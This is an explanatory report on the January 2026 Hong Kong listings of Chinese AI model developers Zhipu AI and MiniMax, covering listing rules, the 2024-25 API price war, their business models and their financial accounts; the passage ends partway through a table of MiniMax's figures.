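# The Hong Kong listings of Zhipu AI and MiniMax in January 2026

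## The two companies and how a Hong Kong listing works

Zhipu AI and MiniMax are Chinese developers of large AI models, the software behind chatbots, coding assistants and video generators. They listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 8 and 9 January 2026 and together raised about US$1.2 billion. Both share prices rose steeply in the first half of the year. By early December both had fallen far from their highs, and MiniMax had traded below its offer price.

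Zhipu AI and MiniMax belong to a group of Chinese start-ups nicknamed the "six tigers", which compete in generative AI with much larger firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance. According to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026), they were the first of the group to go public, and did so before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had announced a public offering.

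### Zhipu

Zhipu began in Beijing in June 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group, a computer science laboratory. Its three leaders met there, according to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026). Tang Jie, the chief scientist, took his doctorate in the group and directs the technology. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, handles the commercial side, and Liu Debing, the chairman, looks after capital. Li Juanzi, another Tsinghua professor, is also a founder and sits on the board. The company uses the name Z.ai abroad. It listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology (stock code 2513) and has since changed its name to Z.AI Co., Ltd.

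Its models are called GLM. The company released GLM-130B, which has 130 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for free download in 2022, and did the same with GLM-4.5, its flagship at the time, in July 2025. Its customers are mostly organisations. By mid-2025 it served more than 8,000 of them, including banks, manufacturers and public bodies. One product for city governments tracks bus traffic and estimates arrival times.

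Before the listing, Zhipu raised more than RMB8.36 billion (nearly US$1.2 billion) in eight rounds. The investors included Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaomi, the venture firm HongShan and Prosperity7, a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, according to Caproasia. No single backer controlled the company. The founders and their holding vehicles, which had agreed to vote together, held about 33% of the shares before the offering. Liu was the largest shareholder on the day of listing, with an interest in 20.82% of the shares, according to etnet's *Company Information*.

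### MiniMax

MiniMax (stock code 0100) is a Shanghai business with a Cayman Islands parent company. Yan Junjie set up the parent in June 2021 and research began in January 2022, so sources differ on whether MiniMax was founded in 2021 or 2022. Yan is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. He previously spent more than six years at SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, where he rose to vice-president and deputy head of research, according to MiniMax's *Management Team*. His co-founder, Yun Yeyi, is chief operating officer.

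MiniMax sells mainly to individuals, and mostly outside mainland China, while Zhipu sells to institutions. MiniMax's best-known app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, lets people talk to invented characters. Another of its products, Hailuo, generates video. By the end of September 2025, MiniMax counted 212 million cumulative users of its apps, with a person who had two accounts counted twice. About 1.8 million of these users had paid for something that year.

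Its fundraising shows how fast private investors had marked the company up before the public could buy.

| Round | Agreement signed | Raised (US$ million) | Value after the round (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | December 2021 | 31.0 | 200 |
| Pre-A | March 2022 | 50.0 | 550 |
| A | May 2023 | 257.0 | 1,157 |
| A+ | July 2023 | 50.0 | 1,600 |
| Pre-B | March 2024 | 654.0 | 2,554 |
| Pre-B+ | December 2024 | 123.5 | 3,124 |
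| Pre-B++ | August 2025 | 390.4 | 4,240 |

The rounds add up to about US$1.56 billion. Just before the offering, Alibaba held 13.7% of the shares, the games company miHoYo 6.4%, the venture investor IDG 2.8% and Tencent 2.6%. Under the listing rules, the controlling shareholders are Yan and his holding companies, because of the voting arrangements described below. *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (Liu, 2025) mistakenly applies the term to the four investors.

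Private investors in both companies had the right to make the company buy back their shares if certain conditions were not met. Accountants treat this obligation as a debt. As the business gains value, the debt grows, and the increase counts as a loss although no cash leaves the company. MiniMax carried US$2.3 billion of these shares as a liability in September 2025. At listing, the right lapses, the shares become ordinary shares and the debt disappears. Both companies also publish an adjusted net loss, in large part because of this accounting treatment. The adjusted figure excludes such items and share-based pay.

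### What a large-model company sells

A large model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text, images or sound. Training uses a great deal of computing power before the first sale, and every answer to a customer uses more. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces often shorter than a word. Developers measure use in tokens and usually charge per million tokens.

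The simplest thing to sell is access through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets another firm's software send requests to the model and receive the results. The model stays on servers the developer owns or rents. Revenue depends on use, so it can grow without a new contract and shrink just as easily if the customer switches to a cheaper model.

On-premise deployment is sold as individual projects. The developer installs the model on the customer's own machines, often adapts it to the customer's data, and books the revenue when the customer accepts the work. This suits customers such as banks and government offices that want to keep their records on site. On-premise projects brought in 84.5% of Zhipu's revenue in 2024. The drawback is that the sales staff must find a new project each time one ends.

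MiniMax's apps use a third business model, familiar from mobile games. They make money from subscriptions, bundles of credits and, in Talkie's case, a good deal of advertising. The apps supplied 71% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and the rest came from its API and services for businesses.

Both companies also release open-weight models for free, publishing the trained numbers so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run the models. Many people call this open source, but systems-analysis.ru's *GLM (Zhipu AI)* uses "open-weight" for the GLM family because a release of the weights need not include the training data or the systems that produced them. Free release attracts programmers, but it can also allow a cloud company to host the same model and charge less than the developer charges for its own API.

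### From filing to first trade

A company that wants to list in Hong Kong hires an investment bank as its sponsor, which checks the business and files a draft listing document with the Exchange. The draft usually goes online straight away, with the price and size of the offering blacked out. Since May 2025, specialist technology companies have also been able to file confidentially through the Technology Enterprises Channel, which lets them keep their accounts from competitors until approval is close. MiniMax first filed on 26 June 2025, and its figures became public in December.

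In between, the Exchange and the securities regulator question the sponsor, and a committee of the Exchange then considers the application at a hearing. Liu reports that MiniMax passed its hearing on 17 December and published its "post-hearing information pack" four days later. The pack is still a draft, though press reports called it a prospectus. Unisound's *聆訊後資料集* (2025), the same kind of pack from a Chinese speech-recognition company, warns readers on its cover not to base any investment decision on it and adds that the offering may never happen.

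The final prospectus is the legal document that investors may rely on, and it describes the company's business, accounts and risks. Zhipu published its prospectus on 30 December 2025, the day its public offer opened. By then, cornerstone investors had already agreed to buy some of the shares. Such investors commit before an offering opens, in return for a guaranteed fixed allotment, and agree not to sell for six months. According to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, the company's 11 cornerstone investors committed more than HK$2.98 billion, over two-thirds of the HK$4.35 billion raised.

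The shares on offer are divided into two tranches. Funds and other professional investors order from the international tranche through the banks. Anyone in Hong Kong with a brokerage account can apply for the public tranche, which starts small. Zhipu's began with 1,871,000 of the 37,419,500 shares on offer, or 5%. The smallest application, for 100 shares, cost HK$11,737 including fees. Applicants paid in advance and were refunded for any shares they did not receive. Oversubscription is how many times orders exceed the shares available in a tranche. When the public tranche is heavily oversubscribed, shares are moved into it from the international tranche under the rules. Because the public tranche is a small part of the deal, its oversubscription can be very high even when demand from institutions is much weaker.

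Zhipu named a single price from the start. MiniMax used the more common method of giving a price range, within which the company and its banks agree on a final price after seeing the orders. MiniMax warned on the cover of its prospectus that the offering would lapse if they had not agreed on a price by noon on a specified day. Even after pricing, the underwriters (the banks that guarantee the sale) can withdraw until 8 a.m. on the first day of trading if certain events occur. Zhipu's public offer closed at noon on 5 January, applicants could look up their allotments from 11 p.m. on the 7th, and trading began the next morning. For about a month afterwards, the underwriters can use an over-allotment option to have the company issue up to 15% more shares, which helps them steady the price.

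Most of a newly listed company's shares cannot be traded at first because lock-ups bar certain holders from selling for a fixed period. Cornerstone investors agree to a lock-up by contract, and the listing rules impose one on founders and some early investors. In a mainland company such as Zhipu, Chinese company law also imposes one on everyone who held shares before the offering. The shares that can be traded are called the free float. When the float is small, modest buying or selling can move the price sharply.

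### Chapter 18C and MiniMax's extra votes

Neither company could have listed under Hong Kong's ordinary tests. The most lenient test requires HK$500 million in revenue in the latest financial year, and in 2024 Zhipu had the equivalent of about HK$340 million and MiniMax about HK$238 million. Both instead used Chapter 18C, a set of rules from 2023 that has no profit requirement and is meant for "specialist technology" companies in fields such as AI, chips and new materials.

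The Exchange looks for evidence that informed outsiders have risked their own money, instead of requiring profits. At least two "pathfinder" investors with recognised expertise must have held substantial stakes for a year before the application. MiniMax's two were IDG, which qualified as a large professional fund manager, and miHoYo, which qualified as a leading company in an industry that uses AI models. Together they held 10.13% at the time of filing, just above the required 10%. This safeguard is weaker than it may look, because a venture fund that bought at a valuation of a few hundred million dollars can be right about the company even if members of the public overpay by buying at fifteen times that price.

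Chapter 18C also divides companies by revenue. A "commercial" company had revenue of at least HK$250 million (US$32 million) in its latest audited year, and a "pre-commercial" one did not. Zhipu met the threshold, but MiniMax, with US$30.5 million in 2024, missed it by about HK$12 million. It had to list as pre-commercial, with a "P" marker on its stock and a warning on the cover of "a higher risk of corporate failure". By the time it listed, its revenue had already passed the threshold, reaching US$53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. The Exchange later approved MiniMax as a commercial company and removed the marker. FinancialReports' *MiniMax Group Inc* lists the announcement around the beginning of April 2026.

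The change mattered mainly because it shortened the lock-ups. Founders may not sell for 24 months if the company is pre-commercial, or 12 if it is commercial. For pathfinders, the periods are 12 months and six. MiniMax had explained in advance that if its status changed, the shorter periods would apply, subject to a wait of 30 days after the announcement. The spring reclassification therefore allowed miHoYo and IDG to sell from July 2026 instead of January 2027.

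MiniMax also has weighted voting rights. Its Class B shares, which only Yan and Yun hold, carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. Based on the share counts that MiniMax published, Yan had an economic interest in about 28% of the company and controlled about 74% of the votes before the offering, which reduced these figures only slightly. But every share has one vote on changes to the articles of association or to the rights of a class of shares, the choice of independent directors and auditors, and a voluntary winding-up. The extra votes end if the holder dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares, so Yan cannot sell or bequeath his control. Zhipu has no weighted voting rights, and its founders rely on their agreement to vote together.

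### Were they the first?

The law firm Linklaters described Zhipu's listing as the "first IPO of a large AI model developer globally". Zhipu's Hong Kong office is in Cyberport, a technology park, which made a slightly more careful claim. Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026) describes Zhipu as the first listed company whose core business is the underlying models for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Both organisations have an interest in calling Zhipu the first, because Linklaters had a client in the listing and Zhipu is Cyberport's tenant.

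The Linklaters version is wrong if taken literally. Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy Zhipu hired for market data, ranked the sellers of large-model services in China by their 2024 revenue. Zhipu came second with 6.6% of the market, and the other four companies in the top five were already listed. The ranking omits their names, but the founding dates and stock exchanges match iFlytek in first place and Alibaba, SenseTime and Baidu in third, fourth and fifth. SenseTime had been trading in Hong Kong since December 2021. Unisound, which also has its own large model, listed there in mid-2025.

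The claim to be first holds only among "pure-play" companies, meaning those that have built their business around large models from early on. That excludes Alibaba and Baidu, which also run shopping or search businesses. It also excludes SenseTime, which made its name in face and image recognition, and iFlytek and Unisound, which started in speech. The distinction is reasonable, if somewhat convenient. Zhipu fits it imperfectly, because it began work on GLM only in 2020, a year after its founding. MiniMax fits technically, but about 35% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from Talkie and Xingye, which an investor could fairly call an entertainment business. With those reservations, the narrow claim seems right, and Zhipu was first by one day. The claim concerns listing order rather than size. MiniMax ranked itself fourth in the world among pure-play companies by 2024 revenue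 from models, and put its share of the whole world market at 0.3%.

### Why Hong Kong

Zhipu first prepared to list in mainland China. In April 2025 it registered with the Beijing office of China's securities regulator for "tutoring", the supervised preparation with an investment bank that comes before a mainland listing. Within months it turned to Hong Kong. Speed and access to foreign investors are more likely reasons for the switch than losses alone, because Shanghai accepted some unprofitable technology companies. The chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX both listed there in December 2025, and their shares soared. New York was hardly an alternative, because in January 2025 the United States had put Zhipu on its Entity List, the register of organisations that may not receive American technology without a licence. Zhipu's offering excluded American investors.

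The choice was easier for MiniMax. It had a Cayman parent, funds that had invested in dollars, customers mostly abroad and a founder who wanted ten votes a share. Hong Kong could accommodate all of this, and the May 2025 reform had made weighted voting easier to obtain, since a company that qualifies under Chapter 18C is now presumed to meet two of the main conditions for it. MiniMax did have to restructure first, because Chinese law limits foreign ownership of certain internet services to 50% and the group had controlled its Shanghai operating company through contracts instead of shares. In May and June 2025 it bought that company outright and moved the Xingye and Hailuo web domains, with responsibility for the licences, to two new firms owned by Yan and an employee. The listing took six and a half months from first filing to first trade.

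A shortage of cash does not fully explain the decision in 2025 to list. MiniMax had about US$1 billion available that September. Shengyun Lu, a consultant quoted by The Star, pointed to the cost of future research and to early backers who were "seeking an exit". Investors' buy-back rights partly support his account. MiniMax's investors suspended these rights just before the June filing and gave them up permanently only on listing, so a failed offering might have left the company facing them again.

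Within half a year of its Hong Kong debut, Zhipu announced plans for a second listing on the mainland, on Shanghai's Sci-Tech Innovation Board, Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*. Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* calls this route "Hong Kong first, Mainland later", in which the Hong Kong market had put a public price on the company and Shanghai would give it another source of the very large sums it still needed.

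## The API price war of 2024 and 2025 and what the companies sold instead

Zhipu needed so much capital partly because API access stopped earning it a gross profit in the second half of 2024. Chinese companies cut the prices of many models by 80% or more that May, and in January 2025 a competitor, DeepSeek, released a much stronger model for free. Most of Zhipu's revenue came from on-premise projects, where margins held up better. Late in 2025 it also began selling programmers a monthly subscription, while MiniMax had revenue from its apps.

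### The cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou laboratory financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 6 May 2024 it released its V2 model at RMB1 (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens, the text a customer sends, and RMB2 per million output tokens, the text the model generates. Five days later Zhipu cut the price of GLM-3 Turbo, its entry-level model, to RMB1 per million tokens. The large internet companies then cut their prices too.

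| Date | Model | Old price (RMB per million input tokens) | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | DeepSeek V2 | new model | 1.0 |
| 11 May 2024 | Zhipu GLM-3 Turbo | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 May 2024 | ByteDance Doubao Pro | new price list | 0.8 |
| 21 May 2024 | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20.0 | 0.5 |
| 21 May 2024 | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | paid | free |

Baidu's move came only four hours after Alibaba's, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China as Alibaba Cloud enters*.

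Some of the advertised discounts should be treated with caution. Fortune (2024) reported ByteDance's claim that Doubao Pro cost business users 99% less than the industry average. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024) gives the figure as 99.3%, which implies an average of about RMB114 per million tokens. Alibaba was then charging RMB20 for Qwen-Long, so ByteDance must have been comparing itself with the most expensive models on the market. Alibaba's own cut of 97.5% is a more reliable figure because it compares the old and new prices of a single model.

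Zhipu cut prices selectively. GLM-4, its best model at the time, still cost RMB100 per million tokens after the May reductions, a hundred times DeepSeek's price. But a developer that charges that much more has to be visibly better. In August, Zhipu made GLM-4-Flash, one of its small models, free.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek kept its prices low with V3, which it released in December 2024. Until 8 February 2025 it charged a promotional RMB0.1 per million cached input tokens, according to Sacra's *DeepSeek Turns Quality Into Margin War*. Cached tokens are ones that DeepSeek's servers have recently processed and kept, such as those in a long document that a customer asks several questions about, and reusing the stored work costs very little.

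R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it roughly matched o1, OpenAI's equivalent. DeepSeek charged RMB4 (US$0.55) per million input tokens and RMB16 (US$2.19) per million output tokens, compared with US$15 and US$60 for o1.

R1 therefore cost more than V2 had. But DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially, and this hurt other Chinese developers. Within weeks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were selling access to R1 on their own clouds. Investors abroad were more struck by how little DeepSeek said it had spent on training V3, and US technology shares at one point lost US$1 trillion. Fortune (2026) considers the open release the more significant event, because it led several other Chinese laboratories to release their models too.

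### Why free weights pull the price towards the cost of computing

A developer that has paid to train a model wants to charge enough per token to recover the cost. If it keeps the weights secret, it can charge that much until a competitor offers an equally good model.

Once a model's weights are public, a cloud company can sell access to it without having to recover any training costs. It pays only for chips, electricity and some engineers, so it profits at any price above those costs. Customers can switch easily, because most providers accept requests in the same format and a programmer often needs to change only a web address and a model's name. Each host therefore has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to the most efficient host's computing costs. The original developer must match that price or lose the business, and either way it recovers little or none of its training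 costs from the API.

This also affects developers that keep their weights secret. A customer who can get R1 for little more than the cost of running it will pay more for another model only to the extent that it is better, and a lead in quality may last only a few months.

A rich rival can produce the same result without giving anything away. ByteDance has advertising income and Alibaba has a large cloud business, and both can use cheap tokens to attract customers who will later buy storage, databases and other services. Zhipu had no other business to subsidize cheap tokens. Sacra's *Quality per Dollar Squeezes MiniMax* cites ByteDance's ability to price close to cost as another source of pressure on independent developers.

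Computing costs differ between companies, which affects who survives. In March 2025 DeepSeek reported that renting the chips for one day's operation would have cost US$87,072, and that charging R1's price for every token would have brought in US$562,027. Its actual income was much lower, since many people used its models free or at a discount, but R1's price was evidently well above DeepSeek's own cost. Less efficient hosts did worse. SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up that runs open models for other companies, spent about RMB1.24 for every RMB1 of revenue in 2025.

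The effect on a developer's accounts appears in its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Research, marketing and office costs come out of what remains. Suppose that a model costs RMB2 in computing per million tokens and that the developer cuts its price from RMB5 to RMB1, as Zhipu did with GLM-3 Turbo. (The RMB2 is an assumption, because Zhipu has not published its cost for that model.)

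| | Price | Computing cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 60% |
| After the cut | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −100% |
| After the cut, with cheaper computing | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% |

In the middle row, more customers mean larger losses. In the last row, engineers have cut the cost by 60% and the business makes money again, but it has to sell 15 times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit as before.

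### Zhipu's cloud margin

Zhipu reports its API and other online services as "cloud-based deployment", separately from on-premise work. The table combines the accounts in Zhipu's prospectus with its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which came out after the listing. Each second-half figure is the full-year figure minus the first-half figure.

| Period | Cloud revenue (RMB million) | Cloud gross margin | On-premise gross margin |
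|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.6 | 76.1% | 53.6% |
| 2023 | 11.9 | 31.0% | 68.2% |
| 2024 | 48.5 | 3.4% | 66.0% |
| – first half | 18.1 | 28.6% | 62.6% |
| – second half | 30.4 | −11.7% | 66.4% |
| 2025 | 190.4 | 18.9% | 48.8% |
| – first half | 29.1 | −0.4% | 59.1% |
| – second half | 161.3 | 22.4% | 44.4% |

The drop from 76.1% to 31.0% in 2023 probably means little. Cloud revenue in 2022 was tiny, and Zhipu recorded no fees to computing suppliers as a cost of sales that year, compared with RMB12 million in 2023.

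Zhipu's gross margin on cloud services was 28.6% in the first half of 2024, which ended only weeks after the price cuts. In the second half, it made a gross loss on these services, spending RMB33.9 million to earn RMB30.4 million. The full-year margin of 3.4% doesn't show this loss because it averages the two halves.

After R1, the price war showed more in Zhipu's revenue than in its margin. Its cloud business took in slightly less in the first half of 2025 than in the previous half-year, although use of its models was growing fast. Guosen Securities (2026), a Chinese broker, puts Zhipu's average daily volume at 2.1 billion tokens in 2023, 200 billion in 2024 and 4.6 trillion in the first half of 2025. Dividing cloud revenue by those volumes gives about RMB16 per million tokens in 2023, RMB0.66 in 2024 and less than RMB0.04 in early 2025.

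Those results are too low to be the prices customers paid. Much of the volume was probably free, since only 15% of the platform's 2.9 million users were paying by January 2026, according to CGTN (2026). But the results roughly indicate how much computing Zhipu was providing for very little money.

### On-premise projects

In those same months, on-premise work still had a gross margin of about 60%. Central state-owned companies were among the main customers, according to China Innovation Watch. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found that telecoms companies, most of them state-owned, supplied 13.6% of on-premise revenue in 2025, and other public-sector clients supplied 29.4%. It says these shares cover nine months, but the overseas sales it quotes alongside them match Zhipu's six-month accounts.

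These projects avoided the price war partly because the customer pays most of the cost of running the model. Their prices are also hard to compare with a price per million tokens, because a bank, for example, is buying installation, adaptation to its records and a warranty along with the model.

The on-premise business also had weaknesses. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu* (2026) calls the delivery labour-intensive and notes that investors had long doubted whether customers would renew. Wages made up 54% of Zhipu's total cost of sales in 2024. Income was also uneven, with about 90% of on-premise revenue for 2024 arriving in the second half. The margin then slipped to 48.8% for 2025 as a whole, which Zhipu attributes to extra staff and other resources for meeting customers' needs. Free models may have contributed, because an agency with capable engineers could now install R1 itself and use that option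 to bargain, but Zhipu's figures do not show how much each factor mattered.

### The GLM Coding Plan

In September 2025 Zhipu began selling programmers a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan. For a fixed monthly fee, subscribers can use Zhipu's models, up to a usage limit, inside coding tools including Anthropic's Claude Code. The cheapest version cost RMB20 a month, about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's own subscription.

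By selling a coding subscription, Zhipu got customers to compare it with Claude, which was expensive and which Anthropic does not offer in China, rather than with Doubao and Qwen, which cost almost nothing per million tokens. When the shares listed, Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, told Bloomberg TV that China's "hyper-competition" had already driven prices down and that charging one-seventh of the price would win customers abroad.

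A fixed fee also suits a coding assistant. The assistant rereads the same program files, so much of its input is cached and cheap to process, and many subscribers never reach their usage limit. But the heaviest users can cost more in computing than they pay.

By the time of the listing, the plan had 150,000 paying developers and annualised revenue of over RMB100 million, CGTN reported. That is about RMB670 a year per developer, or RMB56 a month, so many subscribers must have been on the more expensive versions. Cloud revenue in the second half of 2025 was more than five times that of the first half, and the margin recovered to 22.4%. Zhipu attributes the recovery to more efficient computing, greater scale and higher prices, and also mentions the subscriptions, but does not say how much each contributed. The plan cannot account for all of the improvement, because GLM-4.5, a much better model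 than its predecessors, had come out in July.

Investors who relied on the prospectus in January 2026 saw almost none of this, because its audited accounts ended in June 2025 and showed a small gross loss for the cloud business. Zhipu published the better second-half results at the end of March, after it had raised the plan's price by 30%.

### MiniMax's apps and the M2 model

MiniMax began mainly as an API company. In 2023, 78% of its revenue came from its Open Platform, which sells developers and businesses access to its models, and some custom work for businesses. In 2024, the companion apps Talkie and Xingye brought in 64%. Its video generator, Hailuo, launched in the second half of 2024 and brought in a third of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, nearly as much as the companion apps.

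People who use these apps pay for a character or a video clip and do not care about token prices. MiniMax runs the apps on its own models, so it keeps any savings from cheaper computing. Its overall gross margin rose from −24.7% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2024 and 23.3% in the first nine months of 2025, while Zhipu's cloud margin fell sharply.

MiniMax's apps had a combined gross margin of only 4.7% in those nine months, after a negative one in 2024, while its Open Platform and services for businesses had a margin of 69.4%. One likely explanation is that the business side includes models licensed to run on customers' own systems, and speech and video models, which the price war in text had largely not affected.

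Companion apps in particular bring in very little from each person. Paying users of Talkie and Xingye spent an average of US$5 in the nine months, down from US$8 in all of 2024, while Hailuo's spent US$56. ChinaTalk takes the US$5 as a sign of "razor-thin margins", but low spending does not necessarily mean low margins, and the figure excludes advertising, which supplied 60% of the two apps' revenue. The apps as a group do have low margins, though.

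MiniMax also grew while spending less on marketing. ChinaTalk reports that it cut marketing by 90%, but that can apply to only some of the spending, because total selling and distribution expenses fell by 26%, to US$39.3 million. Monthly users of Talkie and Xingye still rose from 12.4 million to 20.1 million.

On the Open Platform, the number of paying customers rose from about 100 in 2023 to 700 in 2024 and 2,500 in the first nine months of 2025. Their average spending fell from US$27,020 to US$12,454 and then to US$6,167. MiniMax presents the decline favorably, as a sign that smaller customers were joining. That is probably part of the explanation, but lower prices would also reduce the average. Revenue from the platform and the services for businesses was still 2.6 times that of the same nine months of 2024, so higher volume more than offset any price cuts.

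In October 2025 MiniMax deliberately entered the cheap end of the market with M2, a model for coding and for agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). M2 cost US$0.30 per million input tokens and US$1.20 per million output tokens, compared with US$3 and US$15 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. M2 could be priced this low because it has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only about 10 billion of the model's 230 billion parameters. MiniMax also released the weights, so other companies could copy the model, as they had copied R1. A month later it followed Zhipu in launching a coding subscription, which started at about US$10 a month. The accounts in its prospectus ended in September, so they include no income from M2 or the subscription.

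### DeepSeek and the other causes

Pressure from DeepSeek explains the collapse in API prices fairly well. It explains much less well why the Chinese start-ups changed what they sold in these years, although that change is commonly attributed to it.

The dates in May 2024 suggest that DeepSeek started the price war, since its low price came first and Zhipu matched it within a week. Lv credits ByteDance instead, and this view has some merit because DeepSeek was then a small laboratory with few business customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that July that Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product. He considered ByteDance the first to really follow, and said the other large companies then cut their prices too, although their costs were higher than DeepSeek's. Liang had an obvious interest in presenting DeepSeek as efficient and its competitors as burning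 money, but his account fits the price lists, which show Zhipu's best model at RMB100 until much larger companies cut their prices.

Prices had also begun to fall before either of them acted. KrASIA traces reductions back to 2023, when cheaper computing allowed Baidu to lower its effective price by 20%. CDO Magazine points out that by May 2024 Alibaba, Tencent and others had been in a price war over ordinary cloud computing for months. Language models were a new product for companies that were already competing on price. These companies could also keep spending for years. In February 2025 Alibaba promised RMB380 billion for cloud and AI equipment over three years, about 45 times what Zhipu raised before its listing. API prices would probably have fallen a long way without DeepSeek, though perhaps a year later.

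The businesses that supported the two companies through the price war predated it. Zhipu already relied mainly on on-premise projects, which made up 95.5% of its revenue in 2022 and 90.4% in 2023. The share fell further in 2024, after the price cuts. MiniMax's Talkie dates from 2023, when DeepSeek was still unknown outside the field.

R1 more plausibly changed what the companies did in 2025. A machine-written timeline that Caixin Global (2025) published with an article on the offering lists R1's popularity as a blow to Zhipu and others, but gives no figures. Zhipu's stalled cloud revenue in that half-year is consistent with such a blow. Sacra argues that cheap DeepSeek models pushed Moonshot, another of the "six tigers", away from charging extra for one technical strength and towards products such as coding. The same reasoning would apply to Zhipu and MiniMax, but it explains their free releases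 less well, because Zhipu had published model weights since 2022 and MiniMax released its first large open model, Text-01, a few days before R1 came out.

The coding subscriptions owed at least as much to Anthropic as to the price war. Claude Code showed in 2025 that programmers would pay every month for a model that could do real work, and Anthropic's prices were high enough that competitors could charge much less. In September, Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they were based. Zhipu immediately offered to help those companies switch to its own models.

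## Revenue, losses and cash disclosed for 2022 to 2025

The coding subscriptions began too late in 2025 to change that year's accounts much. Zhipu had revenue of RMB724 million and a loss of RMB4.7 billion for the year, while MiniMax had revenue of US$79 million and a loss of US$1.87 billion. MiniMax's loss was much larger relative to its revenue, but about 85% of it came from revaluing its investors' shares, which used no cash. Zhipu's loss came mostly from research spending.

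### Zhipu's accounts

The figures up to mid-2025 come from Zhipu's prospectus, and those for the full year from the results that Zhipu announced after listing.

| RMB million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 190.9 | 724.3 |
| Gross profit | 31.4 | 80.5 | 175.9 | 95.4 | 296.7 |
| Gross margin | 54.6% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
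| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 1,594.7 | 3,180.4 |
| Computing fees in cost of sales | 0.0 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 35.8 | – |
| Net loss | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 | 2,357.9 | 4,718.2 |
| Adjusted net loss | 97.4 | 621.0 | 2,465.6 | 1,752.0 | 3,182.0 |
| Operating cash outflow | 68.2 | 648.0 | 2,244.9 | 1,327.2 | see below |
| Cash at end of period | 218.9 | 1,249.2 | 2,269.2 | 2,552.0 | 2,259.1 |

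Zhipu's revenue grew almost 13-fold between 2022 and 2025, and its research spending almost 38-fold. Most of the research money went on computing. Its fees to computing suppliers for research rose from about RMB20 million in 2022 to about RMB1.15 billion in the first half of 2025, which was 72% of all research spending in that half-year. In the same six months, Zhipu spent about 32 times as much on computing to develop models as on computing to serve customers, which came to RMB35.8 million.

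The price war therefore had little direct effect on the size of the loss. Zhipu's cloud services cost RMB154 million to provide in 2025, equal to about 3% of its loss that year.

A change in how Zhipu obtained computing power makes its growth in spending look somewhat steeper than it was. In 2024 it leased much of its computing equipment, recording the leases as capital expenditure and charging the cost against profit over several years. In 2025 it mainly bought computing as a service, which counts as an expense immediately. Capital expenditure therefore fell from RMB462.3 million to RMB74.7 million, and expenses for 2025 included some costs that would otherwise have been charged in later years.

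On-premise projects supplied 73.7% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025, down from 84.5% in 2024, and cloud services supplied the rest. Zhipu has also begun to divide its revenue by product. General-purpose models for organisations, usually installed on site, brought in RMB365.7 million. "Enterprise-level agents", which carry out tasks using the customer's own records and software, brought in RMB165.7 million. Revenue from agents grew 249%, compared with 71% for the models, and their gross margin was 52.3%, compared with 47.0%. Zhipu decides which label a project gets, so it is hard to tell how different the two products are in practice.

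Subscriptions were still a small part of Zhipu's revenue in 2025. The company spreads subscription income over the length of the contract, and all the revenue it recorded that way totalled RMB56.4 million, so the Coding Plan supplied at most about 8% of the year's revenue.

Zhipu became less dependent on a few large customers as it grew. Its five largest customers supplied 61.5% of revenue in 2023, 45.5% in 2024 and 40.0% in the first half of 2025. The largest supplied 19.0% in 2024, and no customer reached 10% in 2025. The customers are nearly all Chinese. Southeast Asia (Malaysia and Singapore) supplied 11.1% of on-premise revenue in the first half of 2025. Zhipu reports a business footprint in 218 countries and regions, but the notes to the same accounts don't break revenue down by country because it came "substantially" from China.

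At the end of 2025, customers owed Zhipu RMB339.2 million, equal to 47% of the year's revenue, and Zhipu expected not to collect RMB36.0 million of that. Most of the bills were less than three months old, which is normal for a company that completes so many projects late in the year. But Zhipu had not yet received cash for a good part of its revenue growth in 2025.

### MiniMax's accounts

| US$ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2025 | 2025 |
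|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.0 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 53.4 | 79.0 |
| Gross profit | 0.0 | −0.9 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 20.1 |
| Gross margin | – | −24.7% | 12.2% | 23.3% | 25.4% |
| Research and development | 10.6 | 70.0 | 189.0 | 180.3 | 252.8 |
| Purchases from five largest suppliers, mainly cloud companies | 4.5 | 49.8 | 149.0 | 143.6 | – |
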